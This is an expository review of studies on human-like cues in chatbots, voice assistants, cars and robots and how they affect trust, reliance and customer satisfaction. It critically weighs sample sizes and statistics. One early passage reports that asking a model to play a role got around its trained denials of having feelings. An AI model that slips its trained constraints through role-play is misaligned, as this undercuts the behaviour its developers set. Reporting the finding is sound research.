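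| Emotion | Enthusiasm, sympathy, an emotional tone | "Glad you enjoyed it!" |

Karami and colleagues read the replies generously, as they acknowledge. They counted "I see" as a reference to a body, and "As an AI language model" as human-like because it refers to the speaker, although it also tells the user that the speaker is a machine. Their list is a good guide to the range of possible cues, but using it to count cues would make ordinary replies look more human-like than they are.

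Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, used a shorter list of nine cues. Some are claims about the machine, such as having a personal history, relationships, desires or emotions. Others are directed at the user, such as empathy and validation (endorsing what the user feels or thinks). The researchers had three freely downloadable models answer 376,000 questions from Reddit forums about seven countries, then used one of the models, Llama, to mark the cues in every answer, including its own. Two people checked a sample and accepted at least 83% of the marks for every cue.

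Karami and colleagues think that apologies, sympathy and offers of help are mostly deliberate choices by companies, while some of the stranger passages may be a by-product of training on human writing. For example, when they asked a model what it felt like to understand a difficult question, it compared the moment to a light coming on in a dark room. Language models learn to continue text written by people, where "I" usually refers to somebody with feelings.

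That explanation is plausible, but the replies alone cannot confirm it. Pawar and colleagues gave all three models the same short instruction, to answer the question directly as a helpful assistant, and the models still differed consistently in style, so the differences must come from how the developers built and trained them. Developers first train a model on human text and then train it further to give the kind of reply they want, and either stage could be responsible. Comparing the same model before and after the later training would help separate the effects of the two stages.

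Developers also train models to deny having feelings. Karami and colleagues found that these denials appeared in the same conversations as human-like wording, and that asking the model to play a role was an effective way to get around them. A rule requiring chatbots to deny being conscious would therefore leave most of the cues in the table in place.

### One chatbot in ten countries

Researchers compile lists like these, and users may notice different things. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, surveyed 1,100 people in ten countries. Each person chatted with GPT-4o (August 2024 version) in their own language for four or five minutes about everyday subjects such as food. Participants knew it was an AI, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim to be human or to have a body or emotions.

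Afterwards, 68% of participants rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 90% rated it as intelligent, 78% as empathetic and 75% as conscious.

Participants also described in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. The most common answer was the flow of the conversation, which 32% mentioned, while 24% mentioned whether the chatbot understood their point of view and 23% mentioned how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

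Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that researchers have concentrated on the wrong qualities, and that people may have agreed that the chatbot was conscious only because the questionnaire suggested it. They may be right, but the open question was about what had given people an impression, and people normally answer that with something they saw, whereas consciousness is a conclusion they might draw from a smooth conversation. The 75% is also hard to interpret, because a person who ticks "conscious" may just mean that the chatbot seemed alert. Neither figure is much help in estimating how many users believe that a chatbot has experiences.

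The percentages for the written answers are rough. A Google model sorted the answers into 38 categories, and when two researchers sorted a sample of 100 by hand, their agreement averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But sorting errors can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 32% and 0.5%.

Average ratings of human-likeness were higher in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil (3.98 out of 5) than in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea (3.29). Men and women gave similar ratings, as did people who used AI a lot and people who hardly used it. The last result is some evidence against the idea that social responses to machines wear off with familiarity, although it comes from comparing different people instead of following the same ones over time.

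### Four versions of the same chatbot

For the second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited 2,400 people, 400 in each of six countries, and built four versions of the chatbot in a 2 by 2 design. They varied two bundles of cues, each of which could be high or low:

- Design characteristics. In the high version, the chatbot had a human emoji and a local name ("Alex" in English), wrote informally with emojis, and varied the speed and length of its replies. In the low version, it had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral, even style.
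- Conversational sociability. In the high version, the chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. In the low version, it kept to facts and the task.

Chance decided which version each person used, so there were about 600 people per version. These are the differences in ratings of how humanlike it was, on a five-point scale, compared with the version that was low on both:

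| Design characteristics | Sociability | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.20 |
| Low | High | 0.18 |
| High | High | 0.39 |

The effects of the two bundles added up, from 0.20 and 0.18 separately to 0.38 together. In the experiment by Seeger and colleagues, by contrast, non-verbal cues made a chatbot seem less human unless other cues accompanied them. The additive result came from large bundles of cues, however, so some of the emojis, delays and nicknames may still have weakened one another's effects.

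People who used the most human-like version sent more messages than those who used the plainest one (d = 0.25). This may be because the sociable chatbot asked more questions, which people tend to answer, rather than because they liked it more. The users and the chatbot also both wrote more, and each may have prompted the other to do so.

The researchers used a game to measure trust by behaviour. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and decided how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to give back. Someone who sent 50 would keep 50 and get back anything from 0 to 150.

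People sent the most human-like version almost exactly as much as the plainest one (d = 0.002). With groups of this size, the true effect plausibly lies between −0.11 and 0.12, so even a conventionally small effect of 0.2 is unlikely. This is much stronger evidence against a meaningful difference than a small study that failed to find one.

The game is a narrow test of trust, though, because the researchers told participants that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points. It therefore measured whether people expected generosity from a selfish partner. A person could send the chatbot nothing and still believe what it told them about a medicine. But participants also answered questions about trust, including whether the chatbot's information was correct, and those ratings did not rise significantly overall either.

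Schimmelpfennig and colleagues note that the human-like versions did not seem more competent or intelligent. They suggest that people trust a chatbot when they think it can help them and shares their aims, and that a friendly manner alone does not persuade them of either.

### Brazil and Japan

The effects may differ between countries in ways the overall result doesn't show. In Brazil, people who used a more human-like chatbot were more willing to use it again, wrote more, were more likely to see it as a friend and reported more trust. In Japan, people who used the version with high design characteristics and low sociability were less willing to use it again, were less likely to see it as a friend and reported less trust.

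Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions about any one country. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to detect effects of 0.4 or more. They also compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, for a total of 108 comparisons. If the cues had no effect anywhere, about five comparisons would be significant by chance. The Brazilian results all point the same way, but they are not independent, because someone who enjoys a chat will probably rate it well on several questions.

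One proposed explanation for the Japanese results is that people familiar with human-like machines are quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic. But Japanese participants did not clearly find the human-like versions more human, so they may simply have disliked the emojis, the slang or the uneven delays. The most human-like version was rated significantly more human-like only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, so the summary's claim of a reliable increase across all the countries is too strong. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues go on to argue for culturally specific rules, but larger samples in each country are needed to support that argument.

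The experiments also used a single 2024 model and covered only one short text chat on harmless subjects. The researchers wrote their plan for the second experiment beforehand but did not formally register it because of an upload error.

### Warmth and competence

An experiment that varies a chatbot's warmth and competence separately can test whether competence matters more for trust than human-likeness does. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, ran one with 115 people, mostly students in Los Angeles, who talked to a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the chatbot's warmth and competence each varied between minimal, medium and maximal. For the other 57, its cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) each varied across three levels. Everyone tried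 all nine combinations in their group and rated each on seven-point scales.

| Quality raised from minimal to maximal | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No clear change | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No clear change |

Competence affected trust nearly four times as much as warmth did, and had no clear effect on human-likeness. The empathy results suggest that a chatbot gains trust by recognising that a user is worried, but not by claiming to be worried too. Designers could therefore drop claims to share a user's feelings, which are more misleading than recognising those feelings, without losing trust.

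Most of the effect of warmth came from the step between minimal and medium, which accounted for 1.02 of the 1.31 points of human-likeness and 0.54 of the 0.60 points of trust. This may help explain why Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no effect on trust. GPT-4o is sociable by default, so even their plainest version may already have been warm enough that extra warmth no longer increased trust.

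Each participant used more than one version of the chatbot, which probably enlarged the effects. People who meet a curt chatbot straight after a friendly one notice the contrast, whereas most users have nothing to compare theirs with. If each participant had used only one version, warmth might have increased trust less.

### Picture, name and style

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues changed several features together, so their results can't show whether the name "Alex" mattered more than the emojis. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* varied picture, name and style separately across eight chatbots, so its results can distinguish their effects. The chatbots played a financial adviser, and 1,256 people, mostly Americans, each asked one of them how to invest their savings.

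A chatty writing style had the largest effect on how human-like the adviser seemed, raising ratings by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. A photograph of a person instead of a computer added 0.20, a result on the border of statistical significance. Calling the adviser "David" instead of identifying it by a bot's code added 0.01. A company worried about misleading customers would achieve little by removing the name if it kept the chatty style.

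None of the cues significantly affected trust in the adviser's ability or goodwill. But people who found the adviser more human-like trusted it more. The correlation was 0.39 for trust in its ability and 0.59 for trust in its goodwill, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* interprets this as an indirect effect, in which the cues make the adviser seem more human and this makes people trust it. The other possibility is that some people give high ratings to everything. A rough calculation helps to judge between them. If human-likeness does cause trust, and the correlation measures how strongly, then

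effect of cue on trust ≈ effect of cue on human-likeness × correlation

The chatty style raised human-likeness by d = 0.18, so it should have raised trust in the adviser's goodwill by about 0.18 × 0.59, or 0.1. With about 630 people per style, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect that small, so its failure to find one is only weak evidence that there is none.

The same calculation counts more strongly against the indirect explanation when applied to the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues. The most human-like version in that experiment raised human-likeness by about d = 0.32. Multiplying that by the two correlations gives predicted effects on trust of 0.13 and 0.19, both just above the plausible range for the trust game, which ended at 0.12. The comparison is loose, since sending points in a game differs from rating an adviser's goodwill, but it suggests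 that the correlations exaggerate how much human-likeness affects trust.

The financial experiment also measured how risky people thought it would be to follow the advice. Among people who said they knew little about finance, those who found the adviser more human-like tended to trust its ability more, and that trust was associated with seeing less risk. People who considered themselves knowledgeable saw more risk in a human-like adviser. If human-like cues do make anyone less cautious, it is probably the customers least able to spot bad advice. These findings are also correlations, and nobody invested any money.

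### Cues that carry information

A human-like cue may help users more if it tells them something about the answer. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) tested this idea, which they call the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*. According to the model, people calibrate their trust in a machine well when they can predict its mistakes, and a human-like feature improves calibration only if it helps them predict those mistakes.

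In one experiment, 93 Australian students looked at 96 pictures through a simulated submarine periscope and identified each ship's type and direction. A system called SAM gave spoken advice, which the students could accept or reject. SAM was right half the time, because its advice was always correct in clear weather and always wrong in fog.

SAM appeared to some students as a humanoid robot and to others as a camera lens. It spoke in one of three voices. The first was monotone, and the second rose and fell like a human voice, but at random. The third fell when SAM was right and rose, as in a question, on whichever part of the advice was wrong. Students who heard the third voice knew what the rising tone meant and had practised recognising it.

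Carter and colleagues measured calibration with d′, which here shows how well students told good advice from bad.

| SAM's voice | Human-likeness rating | Trust rating | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 0.93 | 4.55 | 2.06 |
| Random rise and fall | 1.65 | 4.90 | 2.16 |
| Informative rise and fall | 2.02 | 5.39 | 4.54 |

Someone equally ready to accept and reject advice would judge about 85% of it correctly with a d′ of 2.1, and about 99% with a d′ of 4.5. The random voice seemed more human than the monotone, but it did not improve students' judgement. Nor did it make their judgement worse, perhaps because they learned after every picture whether they had been right. People who ask a chatbot about their health seldom get feedback that quickly.

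The informative voice signalled every mistake, which is unrealistic because a system that could detect all its mistakes could correct them. The experiment also didn't test a light or written warning that carried the same information, so it cannot show that a human-like voice is the best way to convey doubt. The comparison of robot and lens was a weak test of appearance, because students did not rate the robot as any more human-like than the lens. Using the robot instead of the lens made no clear difference to their trust or their d′.

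In text, a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" is equivalent to the rising tone. Such phrases help users if the chatbot uses them mainly when it is likely to be wrong. If it adds them for politeness, or sounds certain about everything, its wording doesn't indicate when it is likely to be wrong. SAM's random voice had the same flaw, but a chatbot's users may never discover it.

### Chosen avatars and hidden mimicry

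Designers can also make a chatbot seem more personal by letting users shape it or by having it copy them without telling them. *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) compared these approaches in an experiment with 162 American adults, who each talked to a companion chatbot for ten minutes. Some had no picture of the chatbot, some chose one of seven cartoon animals, and others described a picture that an AI then drew. For half of the participants, the chatbot used one friendly, moderately formal style throughout. For the rest, a hidden program analysed their last five messages, including how often they used pronouns and other small words, and adjusted the chatbot's tone accordingly.

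People who designed a picture reported more rapport than people who picked one (3.96 versus 3.53 out of 5), but neither group differed significantly from people who had no picture. Brandt and Wang attribute the difference to creative control, though picking from a small gallery may instead have slightly lowered rapport.

Participants found the chatbot with hidden mimicry less satisfying, less personal and less human-like than the one with a fixed style. They even rated it less adaptive (3.74 against 4.14). Brandt and Wang think its shifts in tone made it seem inconsistent. However, the manipulation was not strong, because the two chatbots matched their users' style equally well on average, and the mimicking one only kept the match steadier as the conversation went on. Neither the picture nor the mimicry had a significant effect on trust.

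People can still like a machine that resembles them if the resemblance is stable. UX Magazine's *Your users know it's a machine* describes three experiments by Castiello and colleagues, each with about 100 people, in which GPT-4 or GPT-4.1 took on a fixed psychological profile. Participants tried two versions and felt closer to the one whose profile resembled their own. This is consistent with the early finding that dominant and submissive people preferred a computer with their own manner.

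Whether users feel close to a chatbot also depends on what they think it is. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people had typed online conversations designed to create closeness between strangers. In emotionally engaging conversations, the AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when it was labelled as human. Participants in other experiments, however, trusted chatbots that they knew to be machines.

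### Why reviews and large experiments disagree

Reviews that pool many studies report better results for human-like cues than the large experiments do. Haresamudram and colleagues summarise two of these reviews. Roesler and colleagues pooled 78 studies of robots, with about 6,000 participants, and found that human-like cues had a medium positive effect on how people respond to robots, including how much they trust them. Blut and colleagues pooled 108 samples, with about 11,000 people, from research on robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service, and also found a positive effect on trust.

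Two later reviews link human-like traits to greater trust. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of 40 publications on chatbots up to December 2024, found that anthropomorphism was associated with greater trust, especially in Eastern cultures, which seems at odds with the Japanese results above. In *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a rapid review, all four articles on the subject agreed that human-like traits improve patients' trust.

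*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025, found mixed results on anthropomorphism. Only five of the studies examined it, and several of the experiments among those five found no effect on trust, or found one only under certain conditions. The review searched for phrases such as "trust scale" and "trust in user interface", so it will have missed relevant studies that used other terms.

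The disagreement comes partly from how researchers measure trust. Of the 33 studies that Abramson and colleagues reviewed, 24 relied entirely on what people said. Carter and colleagues describe an investment game in which people preferred automated partners with more realistic faces but did not entrust more money to them. Participants may also give favourable answers on questionnaires out of politeness towards the researcher, since they can often guess that a smiling robot is supposed to be trustworthy.

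Some reviews also combine correlations with experiments, and others, such as *Bridging the trust gap*, pool correlations alone. How human-like people find a chatbot can correlate strongly with how much they trust it even when adding human-like cues changes nothing, as happened with the financial adviser. Four of Abramson and colleagues' five studies were experiments. In the other, people who saw their voice assistant as more human-like also considered it more honest, but they may have formed both opinions because it worked well.

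Publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results and leave out dull ones, can inflate an average effect. Suppose a cue has a true effect of 0.1, and many teams test it with 50 people per group. If every significant positive result is published but only one in five of the others is, the published effects will average about 0.19, nearly double the true effect. At the same publication rates, the published effects of a cue with no true effect would average only 0.04. Publication bias of this strength could turn a tiny effect into a small one, but it could not produce the medium effect that Roesler and colleagues found.

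Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the machines themselves. Adding a face to a bare industrial arm is a bigger change than making GPT-4o chattier, since GPT-4o already converses fluently. An older meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues, described by Carter and colleagues, fits this explanation. Across 25 studies from 1996 to 2005, giving a system a human-like face explained about 2% of the variation in trust, equivalent to a d of roughly 0.3. Making an existing face more realistic explained only 1% of the variation in what people reported and had no effect on their behaviour.

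An average can also combine effects that differ between machines. In one experiment that Abramson and colleagues reviewed, warmth increased trust more than competence did when the chatbot was human-like, but competence had the larger effect when it was machine-like. A designer could not tell from the average which result applies to their product.

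## Experiments in particular settings, from driving to medical advice

People may welcome a human-like voice from a navigation system and dislike the same voice from a nursing robot. In *Robot Voices in Daily Life*, Schreibelmayr and Mara (2022) played a robot's voice to 163 people in Austria, most of them students, and asked which jobs they would accept it in.

Everyone heard the same German talk about the history and technology of robots, in one of five female-sounding voices. One voice belonged to a professional speaker, and the researchers had removed her breaths so that listeners would take her for a machine. Two were ordinary synthetic voices, a newer one from Amazon and an older one from Microsoft. The other two were distorted versions of the Amazon voice, one with a metallic echo and one with the high pitch of a cartoon character. These are the average ratings out of 5:

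| Voice | Human-likeness | Eeriness | Pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speaker | 3.85 | 2.14 | 4.06 |
| Amazon | 2.19 | 2.41 | 3.15 |
| Microsoft | 1.99 | 2.82 | 2.64 |
| Cartoon | 1.65 | 3.32 | 1.90 |
| Metallic | 1.52 | 3.45 | 2.16 |

The results do not support the uncanny valley hypothesis, which holds that people find a machine eerie when it is almost but not quite human. The more human a voice sounded, the less eerie people found it. But no voice scored between 2.19 and 3.85 for human-likeness, and a valley could lie in that gap. The two least human voices were also distorted, and people may have disliked the distortion, as they seem to have with one of Otto's voices.

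Acceptance depended heavily on the job. Averaged over all five voices, it was 4.07 out of 5 for information and navigation, 3.46 for business and finance, 3.10 for entertainment, 2.84 for customer service, 1.98 for care and 1.68 for companionship. People who found the voice they heard more human-like were more willing to accept it in every job. The correlation ranged from 0.22 for navigation to 0.39 for care, but with this many people the difference could be due to chance.

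So people were most reluctant to accept a talking robot in the jobs where companies have the most reason to make it seem human. But these were opinions about imagined uses, from people who had only heard a short talk.

### Driving

In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley tested whether a name and a voice make people trust a self-driving car. They put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, and the rest had a car that could control its own steering and speed. Some of the people with the self-driving car had its features explained by the experimenter, who also announced what was about to happen. For the others, the car was female and called Iris, and a recorded human voice inside it gave the same explanations and announcements.

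On the second of two short drives, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. The researchers had made the crash virtually unavoidable. They measured each driver's heart rate, and 42 students rated how startled the drivers looked on video.

People in the self-driving car named Iris stayed calmer than people in the nameless one (d = 0.68) and blamed the car less (d = 0.44), but they did not like it or report trusting it significantly more. This pattern is unusual because human-like cues more often change what people say than how they behave.

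However, calmness in a crash is an indirect measure of trust, because a voice that has been chatting for ten minutes might soothe someone who doesn't particularly trust the car. The study also compared a recorded voice with a live experimenter giving the same information, so it doesn't show the effect of adding a voice to a silent car.

Waytz and colleagues argue that people trusted Iris because they saw a mind in her. Their evidence is that drivers who rated the car's human-like mental abilities higher also trusted it more. But the ratings covered how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. A self-driving car can do some of these things, so a driver could rate it highly without thinking it had a mind. People who thought the car was capable would naturally trust it more.

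Both self-driving cars drove the same way, so the name and voice gave people no good reason for extra confidence. Blaming Iris less was fair, since the other driver had caused the crash. The experiment did not include a crash that was the car's fault or a moment when the driver needed to take over, which are the situations where misplaced calm could lead to injury. Waytz and colleagues, whose funding came partly from General Motors, point out that a good self-driving car does little for people who won't use it. That is a fair argument for a voice like Iris's if the car drives better than its owner.

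Jonsson, Nass and colleagues (2005) examined the mood of a car's voice in *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State*. They used film clips to put 40 adults in a good or bad mood. The participants then drove for about 15 minutes in a PlayStation 2 game with a steering wheel and pedals. As they drove, a recorded female voice called Chris, the "Virtual Passenger", made 36 remarks, such as asking what they thought about while driving. The voice sounded energetic for half of the drivers in each mood and subdued for the other half.

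Drivers whose mood matched the voice had less than half as many accidents as the others. They also talked to Chris more and felt more alert.

Jonsson and colleagues call these consequences "enormous", but the evidence is weak. There were only 10 people for each combination of mood and voice. The paper presents the result for accidents as significant, but the test statistic was 4.10, just below the usual threshold of 4.11 for an experiment of this size. The effect size was about 0.64, with a plausible range from zero to about 1.3. In a more direct test of attention, drivers had to honk whenever they heard a horn, and the advantage of a matching voice on this task could easily have been due to chance.

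This experiment also did not include a car without a voice. Jonsson and colleagues cite research in which drivers reacted more slowly while talking to an in-car system, so a voice that says very little may be safest.

The result has been repeated more widely than such a small study justifies. A second paper, *Improving automotive safety by pairing driver emotion and car voice emotion* (2005), describes the same 40 people, and *Bypassing qwerty, PC gets flirty* (2006), a Times Higher Education review of Nass and Brave's book, repeats the accident figure without mentioning how few people took part.

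What a car's voice says may matter more than its emotional tone. In an experiment with 18 drivers aged 55 to 73, Harris and Nass found that a voice warning of hazards ahead had a clear benefit over no system. The benefit probably came from the warnings, since a driver who knows about a hazard can slow down no matter who seems to be speaking.

Jonsson and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which a voice commented on bad driving. The comments clearly helped only when they blamed the road conditions instead of the driver. If that is right, the most effective comment will sometimes be untrue. Chris's claim to have travelled the road many times was a harmless example of the same problem, though a driver who believed it might slow down less for a bend.

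Carmakers have had to make these choices with little evidence. According to the Times Higher Education review, BMW recalled cars with a female navigation voice because German men would not take directions from a woman. Nass then helped choose a male "co-pilot" voice that sounded competent and friendly but avoided the word "I", to make clear that the driver was in charge. The review gives no figures on whether drivers followed the new voice any better.

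### Customer service

Customers often contact a company's chatbot because something has gone wrong, so many are already annoyed. In *Blame the Bot* (2022), Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues examined how these customers respond to a chatbot with a human face and name.

The researchers began with records of 461,689 chats with a telephone company's chatbot, which had a name, a cartoon of a young woman and a page listing her likes and dislikes. Customers had rated 34,639 of these chats. The researchers used software to measure angry language, and counted how often customers used the chatbot's name, which they took as a sign of treating it like a person. Angry customers who used the name gave lower ratings than angry customers who didn't, but using the name made no difference among customers who showed no anger.

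This is weak evidence about human-like design, because every customer had the same chatbot. Customers used its name only about three times in every 100 chats, and a frustrated person may use a name because the conversation is going badly.

Crolic and colleagues therefore ran experiments. In one, 197 people imagined that they had bought a camera for a trip and that it had arrived broken. An angrier version of the story added a late delivery and a phone call in which staff passed them from one person to another. Participants then had a scripted chat with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", who had a face and said "I". The chat ended without a clear solution. A companion experiment used a sad story. Participants gave these average ratings, out of five stars:

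| Story | Automated Center | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| Angry | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Sad | 1.90 | 2.53 |

The difference in the neutral row could easily be due to chance. But the neutral story was not very neutral. In a pretest, people rated the anger they expected to feel at 5.46 out of 7 after the neutral story and 6.06 after the angry one. A later experiment used stories that differed more, with ratings of 3.63 and 5.46. Angry participants again responded more negatively to Jamie, this time by being less willing to buy from the company.

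Crolic and colleagues think Jamie raised people's expectations. Before the chat, participants expected more from Jamie than from the Automated Center, for example that Jamie would take action on their problem (5.50 against 4.94 out of 7). The scripts were the same, and afterwards participants rated what the two had done about equally. On this account, everybody was let down, but only angry customers punished the company for it. Consistent with this, angry customers did not rate Jamie lower when the chat solved their problem.

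The evidence about anger is not strong. Several of the main results only just passed the usual significance test, and one just missed it. The effect on expectations was clearer and appeared in two experiments.

That effect also matters more for users. Jamie's face, name and use of "I" led people to overestimate what the chatbot could do, even though participants were fairly sure they were dealing with a chatbot in the experiment where researchers asked them.

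The last experiment tested a remedy. Before the chat, Jamie warned some participants that some situations were too complex for a bot and that they shouldn't get their hopes too high. Participants who weren't warned expected 1.63 points more from Jamie than they later thought they had got, while those who were warned expected 0.33 points less than they later thought they had got. With the warning, Jamie's human-like features also no longer harmed angry customers' opinion of the company. Participants would have learned little from a disclosure that Jamie was a machine, but their expectations became more accurate when they were told plainly what it could not do.

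Other studies have found that human-like cues soften people's reactions to a failure. In *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues (2025) report that people avoided a brand more after a plain chatbot failed than after a human-like one did. In *Service robot failure*, Bruder and Paul (2026) ran five experiments in which a restaurant robot brought the wrong order. A human-like voice made customers feel more supported than an artificial one did, but a more human-like appearance had no comparable effect. In *No Hard Feelings*, an empathetic AI voice improved customers' satisfaction, especially when the service failed.

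*Humanizing the Machine*, which describes two experiments with 500 and 800 people, also supports Crolic and colleagues' idea about expectations. Minor glitches were enough to cancel the benefits of a highly human-like agent.

The timing of the human-like cue may explain some of the disagreement. Customers saw Jamie's face and name before the chat, when these could still raise their hopes. The restaurant robot's voice mattered after the mistake, when customers knew what had gone wrong and might have wanted someone to take it seriously. Mood could matter too, since Jamie did better than the Automated Center with sad customers. An experiment could test these explanations by varying the customer's mood and the timing of the cue.

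An upset customer may also benefit from a slower conversation. *Human-like AI not always the answer in customer service* (Septianto, 2026) describes research in which people felt more relief after typing about a service problem to a chatbot than after speaking to a voicebot. Septianto suggests that typing gives people time to cool down. In separate research, customers were more satisfied with a robot that recognised they felt "angry" than with one that said they felt "bad". A company could therefore use a text chatbot with no face or voice that identifies customers' feelings accurately.

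All of these results measure how customers feel, not whether they were well served. In Bruder and Paul's experiments, the voice helped most when the restaurant offered no compensation. Rutsatz's (2026) announcement of the study, *It's not just what is said, but how it is said*, suggests using a human-like voice when a company cannot or should not pay. The customer then feels better but still has the wrong meal and no discount. That is a small loss over lunch, but if a sympathetic voice persuaded people to drop a justified claim about a large bill, it would benefit the company at their expense while still producing high satisfaction scores.

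In August 2026, the press reported a more dramatic claim about customer service. Tangermann (2026), in *Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic*, described a paper in the journal *AI & Society* by marketing researchers in Britain, Denmark and Sweden. The paper uses the term "robotoid humanness" for the idea that customers who deal repeatedly with human-like machines begin to copy how the machines communicate. The University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* presents this idea as something the research "has found".

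The paper sets out a theoretical framework, and Tangermann acknowledges that nobody has yet tested it in the real world. Shechtman and Horowitz found that people were more businesslike when they thought they were talking to a program than when they thought they were talking to a person, but that finding is about how people treat machines. To test the new claim, researchers would have to assign some customers to human-like bots for several weeks and then observe how they speak to human staff.

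### Medical advice

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a human-like voice gives an AI symptom checker more influence over people's decisions. They measured people's reliance on the checker directly.

Each of 81 participants read eight short descriptions of a patient. For each, they chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A voice then recommended a diagnosis, and they chose again. The researchers had the voice agree with the participant's first choice in four cases and disagree in the other four.

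Participants heard one voice for the first four cases and another for the rest. The human-like voice took audible breaths and hesitated with "ähm", the German "um". The machine-like voice was low, flat and slightly slow. Both gave the same explanations.

| | Voice agreed | Voice disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
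| Average time for the final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The type of voice had no significant effect on any of these measures. Agreement raised confidence by about one point relative to disagreement with either voice. The difference between the voices was 0.05 points, with a plausible range of −0.33 to 0.24, so the type of voice is unlikely to have a large effect on confidence.

The result for changes of diagnosis is less certain. Each voice disagreed with participants 162 times in total, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points in how often participants changed their diagnosis. A difference of that size would matter to a company with a million users.

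In a questionnaire, participants rated the human-like voice as warmer, clearer and more trustworthy, but no more competent, and their reliance did not measurably change. This fits the finding by Kadambi and colleagues that a chatbot's competence affects trust more than its warmth does. However, participants found even the human-like voice fairly artificial, so the experiment provides little evidence about voices that pass for human.

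Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the results as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports one's existing beliefs, because agreement raised confidence a good deal while disagreement hardly lowered it. But the figure for disagreement combines people who kept their diagnosis, whose confidence fell by 0.36 points, with people who switched, who were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. Those who kept their diagnosis may also have trusted the AI least, in which case one would expect their confidence to drop only a little. Bias may be part of the explanation, but the experiment can't separate it from ordinary differences in trust.

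The frequent changes of diagnosis are more worrying. Participants gave way nearly half the time when the voice disagreed, even though the researchers had scheduled its disagreements. This was understandable, since participants had no medical training and no way to check. But it suggests that a symptom checker with a flat mechanical voice could lead many people to abandon a correct diagnosis. The researchers did not measure how often that happened, because they did not score diagnoses as right or wrong.

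Röthlingshöfer and colleagues conclude that designers should focus on what the system says. They recommend that it match its expressed confidence to its reliability, offer alternative diagnoses and ask users why their first guess might be wrong. The last suggestion is useful when the system agrees with the user, because two wrong opinions can reinforce each other. They cite a study in which pathologists stuck to a wrong estimate of how much of a sample was tumour when an AI gave the same figure.

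One experiment with 81 mostly young people, many of them acquaintances of the researchers, is not enough to establish whether voice matters. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also cite work by Dubiel and colleagues in which the quality of a synthetic voice influenced people's choices between the same options.

### The case for medical AI that seems non-human

Some researchers think that medical AI for patients should avoid human-like cues altogether. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues summarise the argument of Milford and colleagues, who call for "xenomorphic" systems, meaning systems that make their non-human nature obvious. Milford and colleagues have several reasons:

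- Patients could tell more easily whether advice comes from an AI or a doctor.
- Designers who try to make a system look trustworthy bring in cultural biases about what a trustworthy person looks like.
- A human-like system may compete with the relationship between patient and doctor.
- Human-like designs can fall into the uncanny valley.

The symptom-checker experiment tested whether a machine-like voice makes people less easily swayed, and found no sign that it does. This result does not affect the first three reasons, so a hospital could still choose such a voice to prevent confusion about who is speaking, but it shouldn't expect patients to check the advice more carefully as a result.

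The fourth reason looks weak for voices, since Schreibelmayr and Mara's listeners found the human voice the least eerie. A mechanical voice can also be harder to understand, as participants in the symptom-checker experiment reported, which is a serious disadvantage for someone listening to instructions about a medicine. A clear voice that regularly identifies itself as an AI might avoid both problems.

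Research on service robots offers some support for varying the design with the stakes. In *From cafés to clinics*, Merdin-Uygur and Ozturkcan measured how far people tolerated robots' failures, and they recommend less human-like robots where the stakes are high and more human-like ones where they are low. But a clinic might want patients to be less tolerant of a robot's mistakes, because complaints bring mistakes to someone's attention.

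### Telling a machine about embarrassing things

Patients also have to give information, and it can help if the system they give it to seems like a machine. SERVSIG's *When robots feel less judging than humans* (2026) describes research on situations such as buying a stigmatised product or admitting a mistake. People felt less judged by a robot than by a person, which made them more willing to go ahead. A patient who would put off an embarrassing conversation with a nurse might therefore get help sooner from a machine.

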